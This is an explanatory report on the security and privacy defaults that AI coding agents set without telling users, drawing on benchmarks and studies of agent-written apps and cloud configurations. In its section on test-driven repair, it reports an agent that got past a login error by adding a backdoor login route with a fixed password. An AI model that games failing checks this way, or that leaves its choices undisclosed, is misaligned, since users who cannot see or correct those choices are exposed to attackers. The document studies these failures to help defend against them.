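# Privacy and security defaults silently chosen by AI coding assistants

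## What a silent default is and how an assistant comes to set one

An AI coding assistant writes code on request. The simplest ones complete the line a programmer is typing, and the most capable build and publish a whole application from a few sentences of plain English. Any application that handles people's information needs settings for how long it keeps data, what it logs, who may read the records and whether it encrypts them. Users seldom mention these settings, so the assistant or the platform beneath it chooses them, often without telling the user. A silent default is a setting that the user did not specify and was never told about.

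The request "Build a booking app for a small clinic where patients can upload a photo" describes well enough what the app should do, but it leaves at least ten decisions open. The app could plausibly handle each one in two different ways.

| Matter left open | One plausible setting | Another plausible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Retention of photos | Keep every photo until someone deletes it | Delete each photo 30 days after the appointment |
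| Contents of logs | Whole requests, with names and reasons for the visit | Time, type of event and a random record number |
| Who can read records | Any member of staff with a login | Only the clinician the patient booked |
| Encryption | The hosting provider's built-in encryption, with the provider's key | A separate key that the clinic controls |
| Backups | Nightly copies, which the host keeps for a year | Weekly copies, which the host keeps for a month |
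| Password rules | Eight characters and nothing more | Twelve characters plus a code from the patient's phone |
| Session length | Patients stay logged in for 30 days | The app logs them out after 15 idle minutes |
| Analytics | An outside company's tracking script on every page | A count of bookings on the clinic's own server |
| Sharing links | Anyone who has a photo's web address can open it | The link needs a login and expires within an hour |
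| Deletion of accounts | The button hides the account and keeps the records | The button erases the account and its photos |

A receptionist clicking through a demonstration could not tell the two versions apart. The settings also depend on each other, so deleting photos after 30 days achieves little if the backups keep them for a year. The problem with a silent default is that the clinic's owner does not know which version she has, even if the default suits her clinic. A clinic that follows a skin condition over time, for example, has good reason to keep old photos.

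### Coding agents and vibe coding

Assistants differ in how much of their work a person sees as it is being done. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into six levels by what the human still approves. At the lowest level, the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion before it enters the file. At the second-highest, the system plans, writes, tests and submits its changes, and a human looks at the finished result. Systems that work this way are called coding agents. They edit files and run commands in a loop until they judge the task done. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, standing instructions and checks.

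Vibe coding means building software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting the generated code with little or no review. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in February 2025, and people have since used it more broadly for most software development done through conversation with an AI. The narrow sense is the important one for silent defaults, because someone who never opens the code can learn about a setting only from what the assistant reports or from what later goes wrong.

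Flagging means telling the user, before or after the code is written, what choice the assistant made. For the clinic, it could be one sentence saying that photos stay on the server until a member of staff deletes them. A comment in the code is little use, because a vibe coder will not read it. Researchers have only begun to study how often agents flag their choices, including their choice of outside libraries, which can have defaults of their own. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) points out that an agent adds libraries as part of a larger plan, without approval for each one, and that few studies have examined whether it discloses those choices.

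### Missing protections and dangerous code

An inherited default is a setting that a framework, an operating system or a cloud provider chooses when the code doesn't specify it. Suppose the assistant stores the clinic's photos in a bucket (a storage container) at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and doesn't specify encryption. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from the compliance company Vanta, notes that AWS has by default encrypted new buckets since January 2023 and blocked public access to them since April 2023. The photos would therefore be encrypted. The same request and code would have left them unencrypted in a new bucket in 2022, because Amazon had not yet changed the default for all its customers.

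The assistant's code in this example contains an omission, meaning that it lacks a protection even though no line of it is wrong. An insecure construction is code that creates a danger, such as a download address that returns a patient's photo to anyone who requests it. The Vanta study scored the two separately and treated insecure constructions as the more serious failure, because a missing extra protection warrants a comment in code review, while a publicly accessible storage bucket is a security incident.

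They also have to be found in different ways. A scanner that searches for dangerous lines can find an open download address, at least in principle. When the danger is a missing setting, there is no line for it to match. Ordinary tests miss the problem too, because an unencrypted bucket stores and returns photos exactly as an encrypted one does. But someone else can sometimes correct an omission. A large company, for example, may enforce rules that reject unencrypted storage before it goes live. Rules like these don't stop a program from serving a photo to a stranger, and a small clinic probably doesn't have them.

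Hardening means adding protections beyond what the requested function needs, such as a record of every access to the photo bucket. Programmers often set up these protections through infrastructure as code, which consists of files that declare cloud resources, such as databases, and their permissions. A tool then uses the files to create those resources. Data minimisation means collecting, sharing and keeping only the personal data that a purpose needs. For the clinic, it might involve removing the location that a phone embeds in a photo. A neutral prompt is a request, like the clinic's, that describes a function without mentioning security, privacy or compliance.

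### Where informed people agree and where they differ

Some settings have an accepted answer in security practice. The app should store passwords as hashes, never as plain text. A hash is a one-way scrambling that lets the app check a password without keeping it. The patients are safer if a thief copies the database, and nobody at the clinic loses anything, because the login page works as before. An assistant that hashes passwords without mentioning it has set a silent default, but no informed user would object to it.

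How long to keep access logs, by contrast, is a value-laden choice. Informed people differ on it because it trades one interest against another, and more technical skill does not settle it. If a patient complains in November that a receptionist looked up her record in March, a clinic that keeps logs for 30 days cannot investigate. A clinic that keeps them for two years can, but it also holds two years of entries showing who came to see which doctor and when, and a thief who gets into the system gets those too.

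Formal standards also leave much of this open. SOC 2, an audit standard for companies that hold customers' data, states objectives and lets the company and its auditor choose the measures. The Vanta study therefore had to create its own checklist, and acknowledges that another reader could map the same objective to a different technical setting.

The two sorts of choice are harder to tell apart in the case of administrators' access to health records. Security practice favours giving each person the least access that the job requires, but what the job requires can depend on the clinic. In a clinic with four staff, the administrator may be the one who repairs a booking when two patients with the same name get mixed up, and she cannot do that without opening the records. If she has no access, somebody has to call a technician while a patient waits. Unlimited access, however, would let the person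 with the least medical reason to read a diagnosis read all of them. One setting in between would let her open a record only after typing a reason, which the app then logs for a doctor to review.

Some parts of this setting have accepted answers and others do not. The accepted answers are that an administrator page needs a login and that staff should not all share one password. Whether the administrator sees diagnoses is a trade-off, and the right answer for a four-person practice may be wrong for a hospital. An assistant that writes "admins can read everything" settles both parts in one line of code. The distinction seems most useful when applied to each question within a setting, because a heading such as "access control" usually covers questions of both kinds.

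### How a value gets set

Jha and colleagues describe the usual sequence inside a coding system. The harness first gives the model the request, the conversation so far, any instruction files and whichever project files look relevant. The model then writes code, filling in whatever the request leaves unspecified with what its training and that material make likely. The harness runs the program and its tests and returns any error messages, and the model revises the code until the errors stop. Once the app is live, the framework and the hosting provider supply the values that the code doesn't set. A retention period for the clinic's photos could be set at any of these points. If it isn't, the photos are kept indefinitely.

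The evidence for these causes is uneven. Controlled experiments have measured the effects of surrounding code and standing instructions. The influence of common training code is inferred from what models produce. The evidence on rewarding models for code that runs combines some direct tests with a fair amount of interpretation.

Coding agents can be very consistent in the choices they make unprompted. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents from two companies a small web project with all the relevant examples removed, and asked for a new feature that could be written in either of two equally correct ways. They tested six such pairs, including whether to send a task's number as a number or as text. In 359 of 360 runs, the agents made the same choice, which was the most direct expression of the task, without an extra conversion or wrapper. All six pairs concern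 style, so the result does not show what agents do about privacy. But agents may similarly save a patient's photo without scheduling its deletion, because saving it is the most direct way to handle it and a deletion schedule is an extra component that the user didn't request.

It is less certain why the choices are so uniform, but the usual explanation is the code that models learn from. The best-documented case is a short piece of code for a file server that appeared around 2010. It joins the name of the server's public folder to whatever address the visitor sends, so a visitor who sends an address full of "../" can get outside that folder and read other files on the machine. In the clinic's app, a photo server of this kind could expose the password file. Web browsers remove the "../" before sending an address, which may be why developers who tested the code thought it was safe. In *Eradicating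 the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) found exploitable copies in 1,756 public projects. They then asked several chatbots, including GPT-3.5, for a simple file server, and 76 of the 80 resulting programs had the same flaw.

Other studies make a similar inference. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that models often wrote login details straight into the code, in every programming language it covered, and suggests that they learned this from public code that does the same. *Broken by Default* (2026) bases its inference on the fact that different models left out the same check when reserving memory in C, as does most C code on the internet. These inferences are plausible, but neither these studies nor Akhoundali and colleagues tested them by changing the training data and seeing whether the output changed.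 A model might also leave out a check because the task does not need it. The Vanta study found that models apply the controls that programmers normally include in a given piece of code. That finding fits either explanation, and the study calls its own account an untested hypothesis.

The mechanism behind inherited defaults, by contrast, is known. The provider publishes the setting, and it applies when the code doesn't specify one. It is harder to know how many of a generated app's settings are inherited, because that takes an inspection of the running system as well as the code.

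Training also rewards code that runs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *AuraForge* that the public training collections for coding agents rely largely on functional tests, which check whether a program does what the request described. Both versions of the clinic's app get the same mark on such tests, so training doesn't favour either one. They tested an alternative by training a small open model on solutions that had also passed security tests. On a set of Python tasks, the share of its solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9%. Most of that gain came from the model solving more tasks (28.0%, up from 12.9%). Among the solutions that worked, the secure share rose modestly, from about 16% to 21%.

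In a second experiment, *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger open model only on working, secure solutions. When the model built web backends (the server side of an app) from scratch, its rate of secure solutions rose from 18.5% to 27.9%. When it added features to existing projects, the rate fell from 13.3% to 9.3%, even though more of its code worked. *SecureVibe* concludes that the model had learned to copy the functional part of the examples. Adding detailed hints and exercises in planning for security and writing security tests brought the rate for existing projects to 15.3%. Training therefore changes the defaults, but training on secure code does not always make them more secure. Companies do not publish their full training recipes, so the role of training in the defaults of the leading commercial models remains an inference.

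The same pressure operates during a session, whenever the harness feeds failed tests back to the model. In *SecureVibe*'s comparison of two models, runs of the less secure one tended to end once the functional tests passed, and they were less than half as likely to include effective planning or testing for security needs that the request left unstated. This is only a correlation, since the models differ in many other ways. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), attacks on one model's web program succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests to work with, and 42% of the time when it had repaired its code until the functional tests passed. One model and one type of program can't support a general claim, but the mechanism is plausible. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) traced 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities it found in published apps to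 repairs of this kind. In one of them, an agent got around a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password, which let in anyone who knew the password.

The harness's standing instructions have a large effect where researchers have tested them. Zhu and colleagues put a one-line rule about data format into the instruction file that the harness loads at the start of a session. In four open-source projects whose existing code did the opposite, agents wrote working code that followed the rule in 117 of 120 runs; without the rule, they never did. Deng and colleagues recreated the points at which 70 vulnerabilities had entered real apps and had an agent redo the same tasks. The vulnerability came back in 25.7% of runs with the ordinary harness and in 11.9% when the harness included security instructions. In both experiments, the researchers added the instructions themselves. A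 commercial app builder has its own instructions, which its customers may never see, and these could set the clinic's defaults before the owner types anything.

The last influence is the code already in the project. Zhu and colleagues restored the examples to their test project, this time all written in the way that agents had avoided, and 359 of 360 runs followed them. The prompt there told agents to respect existing conventions, which makes the result less surprising. But in the four open-source projects, without that instruction, agents copied the nearby way of handling errors in all 945 runs that the team could score. Three example files for the same kind of record led to adoption in 96% of runs, while three for a neighbouring kind did so in only 4%. If that difference carries over to privacy settings, a strict deletion rule in the clinic's billing code might not lead an agent to apply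 the same rule to its photos.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the direct evidence for security. The researchers cut a piece out of real C and C++ projects at a spot with a known memory flaw, asked agents to fill the gap, and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. Across five models, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. In a second test, the agents built a new web backend beside finished ones that they had no need to consult. The effect was much smaller. Insecure backends lowered the rate of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. When the researchers asked agents to explain their flawed code, 76.5% of the answers pointed to another place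 in the project. These explanations are much weaker evidence than the paired comparison of safe and unsafe code, because a model can produce a plausible reason after the fact.

*SoK* (2025), an earlier study of security problems in AI coding, found the opposite. It showed models either vulnerable or repaired code and concluded that they did not pick up vulnerabilities from the examples. It used short, self-contained functions, whereas in the experiment where Sun and colleagues found the larger effect, the agents had to read the surrounding project to complete the task. That may explain the difference, though nobody has run the two set-ups side by side.

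Information missing from a repository can also affect an agent's choices. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) argues that teams record many of their decisions in planning tools and documents outside the code, and that an agent without access to them uses the first pattern it finds. The clinic may well have a rule about how long it keeps patients' photos, but if that rule is only in a binder at the front desk, it won't influence the app.

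## Tests of application code written without security instructions

An agent's defaults are easiest to see when someone asks it for an app without specifying security settings, then inspects the result. The research firm Amplifying ran such a test in April 2026, giving the same requests to Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4 (Ong and Vikati, 2026, *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*). Both companies have since released stronger models.

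### Two agents and six prompts

Each session had six prompts, and each prompt added to the code from the one before. The agents first built registration and login, then file uploads, a search function, administrator functions and a way to receive signed messages from an outside service. The last prompt told them to prepare the app for public use. The agents worked without supervision and could run any command. Ong and Vikati ran three sessions per agent in each of two web frameworks, FastAPI (for Python) and Next.js 14 (for TypeScript), for a total of 12.

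The researchers then ran 33 tests on each finished app. Twenty-five checked requirements stated in the prompts, and eight checked protections that nobody had requested. The prompts asked for a good deal of security, telling the agents to require a valid login token, keep ordinary users out of the administrator pages and never expose internal error details. So if an app lets an ordinary user delete accounts, the agent has failed to follow an instruction. The agent's defaults show up in the eight unrequested protections and in the methods that the prompts didn't specify.

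| Unrequested protection | What it guards against | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login gives no hint whether an account exists | Finding out who is registered | 6 of 6 sessions | 6 of 6 sessions |
| Blocks file paths that lead out of the upload folder | Access to other files on the server | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Copes with a negative page number | Errors from malformed requests | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
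| Rejects the password "a" | Easy guessing | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Slows down after 20 failed logins (rate limiting) | Automated guessing | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Header against framing | Another site embedding the page to trick users into clicking | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Header that fixes file types | A browser running an uploaded file as a script | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Header that requires encryption | Unencrypted connections | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

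The headers in the last three rows are short instructions that a server sends with each page to restrict what the browser does with it. Claude Code passed 41.7% of these tests and Codex 39.6%, a difference of one password check in one session. Three protections appeared every time and four never did. The app works without the missing four, which fits the preference for the most direct solution that Zhu and colleagues found in matters of style, but eight tests are too few to establish a rule.

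In nine of the 12 sessions, the app accepted a one-letter password. Claude Code's apps hashed the password with a well-regarded method, but hashing does little to protect a password that is so easy to guess.

The missing rate limiting is harder to judge. Ong and Vikati point out that many companies limit login attempts in a separate service in front of the app, so the finished system may have rate limiting even if the code does not. A small clinic may well have no such service, though. The sample is also small, and every session built the same app. Zero out of 12 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%.

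Other tests had similar results. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that the security company Tenzai tested five agents, including Cursor and Claude Code. The agents did well at preventing SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. But the researchers' summary for the conference AppSec Day Israel reports that security headers and login rate limiting were absent, and that in almost all cases the agents had not attempted such controls. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test of Claude, Codex and Gemini agents in which every codebase contained a rate limiter, but no agent had connected it to the app, so someone who searched the code for rate limiting might reasonably have assumed it was working.

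### Passwords, tokens and public documentation

The two agents in the Amplifying test differed more in how they built things than in what they left out. To hash passwords, Claude Code always installed bcrypt, an outside library. Codex used built-in functions, choosing PBKDF2 with 210,000 rounds in Python and scrypt in TypeScript. All three are deliberately slow, which makes passwords harder to guess, and a security reviewer could approve any of them.

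Claude Code and Codex showed a similar split on login tokens, the signed pieces of text that prove to an app that a user has logged in. Claude Code used a token library in all six of its sessions, while Codex wrote its own token code in at least two of its six. Codex's Python version compared signatures in a way that could in theory leak information through tiny differences in timing, although this would be hard to exploit over a network.

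Neither approach is clearly better. Every outside library is another thing an attacker could compromise. On March 31, 2026, for example, an attacker hijacked the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a very popular JavaScript library, and published two versions containing a program that let the attacker control victims' computers remotely. Writing the code from scratch avoids that risk but creates security code that somebody has to review, and in vibe coding nobody reviews it. Ong and Vikati report what the agents built but not what the agents told the user, so their results don't show how many of the defaults were silent.

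The report is inconsistent about PBKDF2. Its limitations section states that Codex's version passes the password test, but its FastAPI section partly attributes Codex's lower score there to PBKDF2. Codex met 23 of the 25 stated requirements on FastAPI, and Claude Code met 24. If PBKDF2 should have passed, the agents would tie on FastAPI, and Codex's total across both frameworks would rise from 83.3% to 85.3%, just above Claude Code's 84.7%. The ranking of the two agents therefore depends on the scoring of PBKDF2, a method the report itself considers sound.

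One default came from the framework, FastAPI, which automatically generates a description of every address in the app, including what each one accepts and which ones need a login, and serves it to anyone who asks. A single line of code would have turned this off, but both agents left the description public, even after the prompt about preparing for production. Codex also left up an interactive page for trying out the addresses. Ong and Vikati treat this as help for an attacker who is looking around, not as a break-in by itself.

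Four static scanners, which examine code and its libraries without running the app, found nothing in any of the 12 sessions. An automated scan of the running FastAPI apps identified only the server software. The researchers found the public description by requesting its address themselves.

### The framework's share of the result

Both agents met more of the stated requirements in FastAPI than in Next.js. Claude Code averaged 96% in FastAPI and 73% in Next.js, and Codex averaged 92% and 75%. Each agent got the same score in all three of its FastAPI sessions, while individual Next.js sessions ranged from 56% to 92%. Ong and Vikati report a 23-point gap, which matches Claude Code's scores (the average gap for the two agents is 20 points). When they removed six tests that FastAPI's built-in components make easier, the gap fell to about 12 points, so roughly half of it comes from what the framework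 supplies.

The last prompt, for example, asked the agents to let pages from exactly one other website read the app's data. Browsers normally block this unless the app's server allows it. FastAPI has a component that takes the permitted address and handles the whole exchange with the browser, in about four lines of code. Next.js has no equivalent, so the agents had to write the exchange themselves, and Codex got it wrong in at least two of three sessions. File uploads followed the same pattern. The prompt allowed only two types of data file, but in two of Claude Code's three Next.js sessions the app also accepted Windows programs.

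Ong and Vikati attribute the remaining 12 points to the agents' own weaker code, which is plausible. However, all six Next.js sessions also failed the study's basic check of whether the app worked. Each prompt built on the one before, so a broken login could make later tests fail for reasons that have little to do with security judgement. The two frameworks also use different programming languages, and comparing only two frameworks cannot separate these causes.

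Even so, the choice of framework seems to matter a lot for the other defaults, and vibe coders often leave that choice to the assistant. A framework with more built-in parts is not safer in every respect. For example, FastAPI made uploads safer but also published a list of the app's endpoints.

### Vulnerability benchmarks and tests of defaults

Most research on AI-written code counts vulnerabilities. *Broken by Default* recounts an early example, a 2021 study in which Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in 89 scenarios and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its suggestions. Copilot at the time completed code as a programmer typed, and the 40% figure is now only of historical interest.

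A vulnerability benchmark checks code for known kinds of flaws, while a test of defaults records what the assistant chose for a setting that the request left open. A clinic app that keeps patients' photos forever could pass every vulnerability test, because storing a photo securely for 20 years is not a flaw that an attacker can exploit. An agent can also create a vulnerability by getting an explicit instruction wrong, as Claude Code did with the uploads, and that kind of vulnerability does not come from a default.

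Benchmarks also need a right answer to score against, so they tend to skip value-laden choices. The Amplifying test has this limit too. Its last prompt asked for request logging, but the report gives no result on what the logs recorded. The report also doesn't describe what happened to users' files when an administrator deleted their accounts.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The researchers removed each feature, used a model to describe it as an ordinary feature request without mentioning security, and asked agents to write it again. One set of tests checked whether the new code worked, and a hidden set checked whether it was secure.

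The SWE-agent harness, running the 2025 model Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working solutions 57.0% of the time, but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure. Roughly four in five working solutions were therefore vulnerable. The researchers chose features that human programmers had originally implemented insecurely, so the original code would have scored zero on the combined measure. The figures therefore do not estimate how often ordinary code is insecure.

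One failure involved session length, one of the settings the clinic left open. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro had to rebuild the part of a library that keeps users logged in. Its code stored the maximum length of a session but never compared it with the session's actual age. A developer could set a 15-minute limit and see it in the configuration, but a login cookie stolen months earlier would still work.

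The feature requests in SusVibes did not mention security, but in the main runs Zhao and colleagues added a general reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. SusVibes is therefore not a pure test of neutral prompts, and agents without the reminder might do worse.

The security company Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard that tests newer agents on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. According to *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026), the company excludes 21 tasks from the scores because their tests are unfairly strict, for example by demanding the exact wording of an error message. It also removes solutions that an agent copied from the published repair. SWE-agent with Opus 4.6, for example, appeared to produce secure code for 64% of tasks before the correction, but only 1.5% after it.

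The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* as of mid-2026 with the September results from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

| Agent and model | Date (2026) | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
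| Codex, GPT-5.4 | March | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Newer models have clearly improved on this benchmark, by much more than the two or three points of uncertainty that Compagna recommends assuming. But more than half of the working code from the best of them still had the flaw. The harness also affects scores. Endor Labs found that Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, scored 19.6% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the product around it.

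Home Assistant, a program for controlling devices in the home, once served its error log at an address that required no login, so anyone on the network could read it. Only Fable 5.1 securely solved a task involving this log. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes how the agent read the code that serves fixed files, noticed that such addresses skip the login check, and put the log behind a login. The request did not mention this requirement, and the agent had to read parts of the project that it did not need to change to find it.

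The table includes both products from the Amplifying test. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 were almost level on unrequested protections in that test, but on SusVibes tasks the secure share of Codex's working code was about two and a half times as high as Claude Code's. Two products cannot prove much, but this is what one would expect if the tests measure different abilities. The higher scores of September 2026 are therefore weak evidence about rate limiting or security headers, since a newer model could avoid many more known flaws without adding any protections that the user didn't request.

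### Results from neutral prompts

BaxBench, a benchmark in which researchers attack small web backends written by a model, includes a prompt with no security reminder. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) used this prompt as a baseline and found that 65% of the working programs withstood every attack when the model answered directly. When an agent wrote the code, the figure was 70% in FastAPI and 75% in Flask, both Python frameworks. The samples were small, with only 28 direct attempts, of which 17 both worked and withstood the attacks. Even without a reminder, these rates are much higher than those on SusVibes, most likely because SusVibes consists entirely of features that human programmers had previously implemented insecurely.

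*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests cryptographic code, which encrypts data, signs it or generates secret keys. The benchmark has 150 Python tasks, such as encrypting a message and storing it. The neutral version of each task asks for "production-ready" code and gives no guidance on security. The scoring counts omissions. For example, a program that encrypts a message but can't detect whether someone has altered it is scored as vulnerable, unless the prompt leaves that job to another part of the system. This makes CIPHER more informative about defaults than most vulnerability benchmarks.

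Across seven models, 74.2% of the programs written from neutral prompts had at least one vulnerability. The rate was 68.8% for GPT-5.1 and 90.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a much smaller open model, had the lowest rate, 53.7%. This ranking calls for caution because CIPHER does not check whether a program works, and a short program that does very little has less code that could be flagged as vulnerable.

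GPT-4o scored the programs, and in a manual check of 210 programs it was right about 86% of the time. Its list of 58 vulnerability types ranges from severe ones, such as a secret key written into the code, to minor ones, such as a password that stays in the computer's memory longer than necessary. A program with even one finding of any type counts toward the 74.2%. The figure is best read as the share of programs to which a strict reviewer would object, and the share that an attacker could break into is probably lower.

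*Broken by Default* reported a very different figure for cryptography. It gave seven models 500 short programming tasks each and found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs, but in only 25% of those that involved cryptography. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in both studies, and the other models were of broadly similar ages, so the gap probably has more to do with the tasks and how each study counted vulnerabilities than with the models.

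The highest rates in *Broken by Default* were for integer arithmetic (87%) and memory allocation (67%), mostly in C. Much of this matters little for the clinic's app, because Python and TypeScript manage memory automatically. The rate for authentication, which includes password hashing, was 44%. Both agents in the Amplifying test hashed passwords soundly every time, but they used newer models and built whole apps, so the results aren't directly comparable.

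The models in *Broken by Default* were mostly small or old by 2026 standards. They included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3. The overall rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

The study describes its method as formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about what a program can do. Where code calculates how much memory to reserve, a solver searches for a number large enough to make the result wrap around to a small value, so that the program reserves too little. The solver proved 1,055 findings this way, and the rest depend on matching suspicious patterns in the code. Even the proofs assume that the number can take any value, though in a complete application another part of the code might have limited it first. The researchers built attacks for seven selected examples, and six succeeded.

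The study also instructed the models to return complete, runnable code without commentary. They therefore had no chance to warn the user about anything they had left out, which limits what the study can show about silent defaults. In a follow-up, the researchers returned 89 programs with proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified the flaw in 70 of them (78.7%), which suggests that missing knowledge was often not the cause. But the researchers did not include any secure programs, so it is unclear how often the models would have reported flaws in secure code.

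## Tests of cloud storage, databases and logging set up by assistants

An app like the clinic's depends on cloud services to store its files, run its database and keep its logs, and an assistant may have to set these up too. Most of the possible mistakes in that setup are omissions. Vanta's August 2026 study, *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, looked for them by checking generated code against lists of expected protections.

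The researchers based the lists on the audit standard SOC 2. Vanta sells software that automates SOC 2 compliance, so it benefits if generated code turns out to need compliance checks. But it published every prompt, program and score, so readers can rescore the code themselves.

### Four tasks without security wording

The researchers gave four tasks to three of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The models had to write a Python script for storing files in Amazon's S3 service, a login service, a configuration for a database on Amazon's RDS service, and an upload handler that stores documents along with people's names and email addresses. The database configuration used Terraform, the most widely adopted infrastructure-as-code tool. The prompts described only the function. (The study also ran each task with one extra sentence about SOC 2, which raised nearly all the scores.)

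The researchers wrote 12 to 15 yes-or-no items for each task before they saw any code. They scored the programs by reading them, without running them. Each model wrote only one program per task, and each item is worth seven or eight percentage points, so small differences between models could easily be chance.

| Task | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Protections that both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 left out |
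|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login service | 86% | 79% | 86% | A second login factor; restrictions on cookies; a way to disable old accounts |
| Database | 77% | 77% | 88% | An encryption key that the customer controls; a rule that all connections use encryption; logins through Amazon's permission system |
| Upload handler | 50% | 50% | 75% | Encryption of stored files; a deletion rule; a check of each file's real type; a malware scan |
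| Storage script | 47% | 47% | 50% | A rule that all connections use encryption; old versions of files; an access log; a deletion rule |

The models added several protections without being asked. Their login services hashed passwords with well-regarded methods, and their database configurations encrypted stored data, kept backups and guarded against accidental deletion. Logging was less consistent. Fable 5 recorded login events but Opus 4.8 did not, and neither model's storage script turned on an access log. Both models set how long to keep database backups, but neither set a date for deleting uploaded files, so the clinic could keep those files indefinitely.

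All the database configurations kept the main password out of the code, as the list asked, but this doesn't always keep it out of Terraform's "state" file. That file records everything Terraform has created, and any password that passes through Terraform is stored there as plain text. Pulumi's *aws.rds.Instance* (2025), the manual page for a similar tool, includes a warning about the same problem. Fable 5 avoided it by having Amazon generate and hold the password. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 generated the password inside Terraform. Opus 5 mentioned the exposure, but only in a code comment.

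The scoring also treats some value judgments as if they had a right answer. For example, keeping old versions of files earns a point because it lets the clinic recover a photo that someone overwrote. But it may also preserve a photo that a patient asked the clinic to delete.

### Protections that are part of the ordinary code

The researchers predicted that the models would do well on application security, badly on infrastructure and worst on data retention and deletion. They expected the database configuration to score between 40% and 60%. It scored 77% for the first two models, 30 points above the storage script, although both tasks involved setting up cloud services.

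Their new explanation is that models apply a protection when it is part of how programmers normally write that kind of code. Code for a login page nearly always hashes the password, so the models hash it too. In Terraform, a database definition has a fixed list of attributes. The list includes encryption, backup retention and deletion protection along with the database's name and size, so a model comes across them when it fills in the definition.

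A storage script that uses boto3, Amazon's Python library, can complete its task with one call to create a bucket and another to upload a file. Hardening the bucket takes four more calls. The request doesn't require them, and the script runs without errors if they are missing.

The storage script scored low partly because protections that Amazon already supplies were counted as missing. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each met 7 of the 15 items. The eight they missed included calls to turn on encryption and block public access. Amazon's defaults have covered both since April 2023, and customers can no longer turn the encryption off, according to AWS's *Default encryption FAQ*. With credit for both, the script meets 9 of 15 items, or 60%, and the gap with the database shrinks from 30 points to 17.

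Which of Amazon's default protections apply to a script's files depends on the bucket where it stores them. Amazon encrypts new files in both old and new buckets, but it blocks public access by default only in buckets created after the change announced in AWS's *Heads-Up*. If the script saved photos to a bucket the clinic had created in 2021, the photos would be encrypted, but the bucket might still allow public access. In either case, Amazon's defaults don't add the missing access log or deletion rule.

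The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because they formed it after seeing the results and had only four tasks to go on. Other explanations also fit. A request for a database configuration may look like work on a real system, for instance, while a request for a short script looks like a demonstration. The researchers raise a similar concern, since every program was written in an empty folder with no existing code. All three models also come from one company, so its training could be responsible for the pattern. One way to test the hypothesis would be to ask for the same bucket twice, once in Python and once in a tool that lists the protections as attributes.

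### Dangerous code and a scanner's mistakes

Insecure constructions were rarer than omissions. The researchers found four in the 12 programs written from neutral prompts:

- Fable 5's upload handler left a debugging console switched on. A visitor who triggered an error could use it to run any code on the server.
- The same program let anyone download other people's documents without logging in.
- Opus 4.8's upload handler also had open downloads, and one of its addresses returned every stored name and email.
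- Opus 5's database configuration could delete a database without saving a final copy.

According to the study's text, the first three were in three different programs, but its table lists only two. Opus 5's upload handler had neither the console nor the open downloads.

These counts depend heavily on what the researchers searched for. They first looked for four dangerous acts, such as making a bucket public or writing a password into the code. This search produced ten alarms across the first two models' 16 programs (from both prompt versions), all of them false. The researchers suspected that their list was too short, so they added five more types of danger and found the first three problems in the same files. The count of four problems is therefore a minimum.

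None of the six upload handlers wrote a user's email address to its log, including the three from neutral prompts. They logged only document identifiers. The researchers had put the odds at roughly even that at least one handler would log an address, since programmers commonly write a log line with "upload from" and the user's address. The models got this privacy default right without being told, though the sample was only six programs from one family of models.

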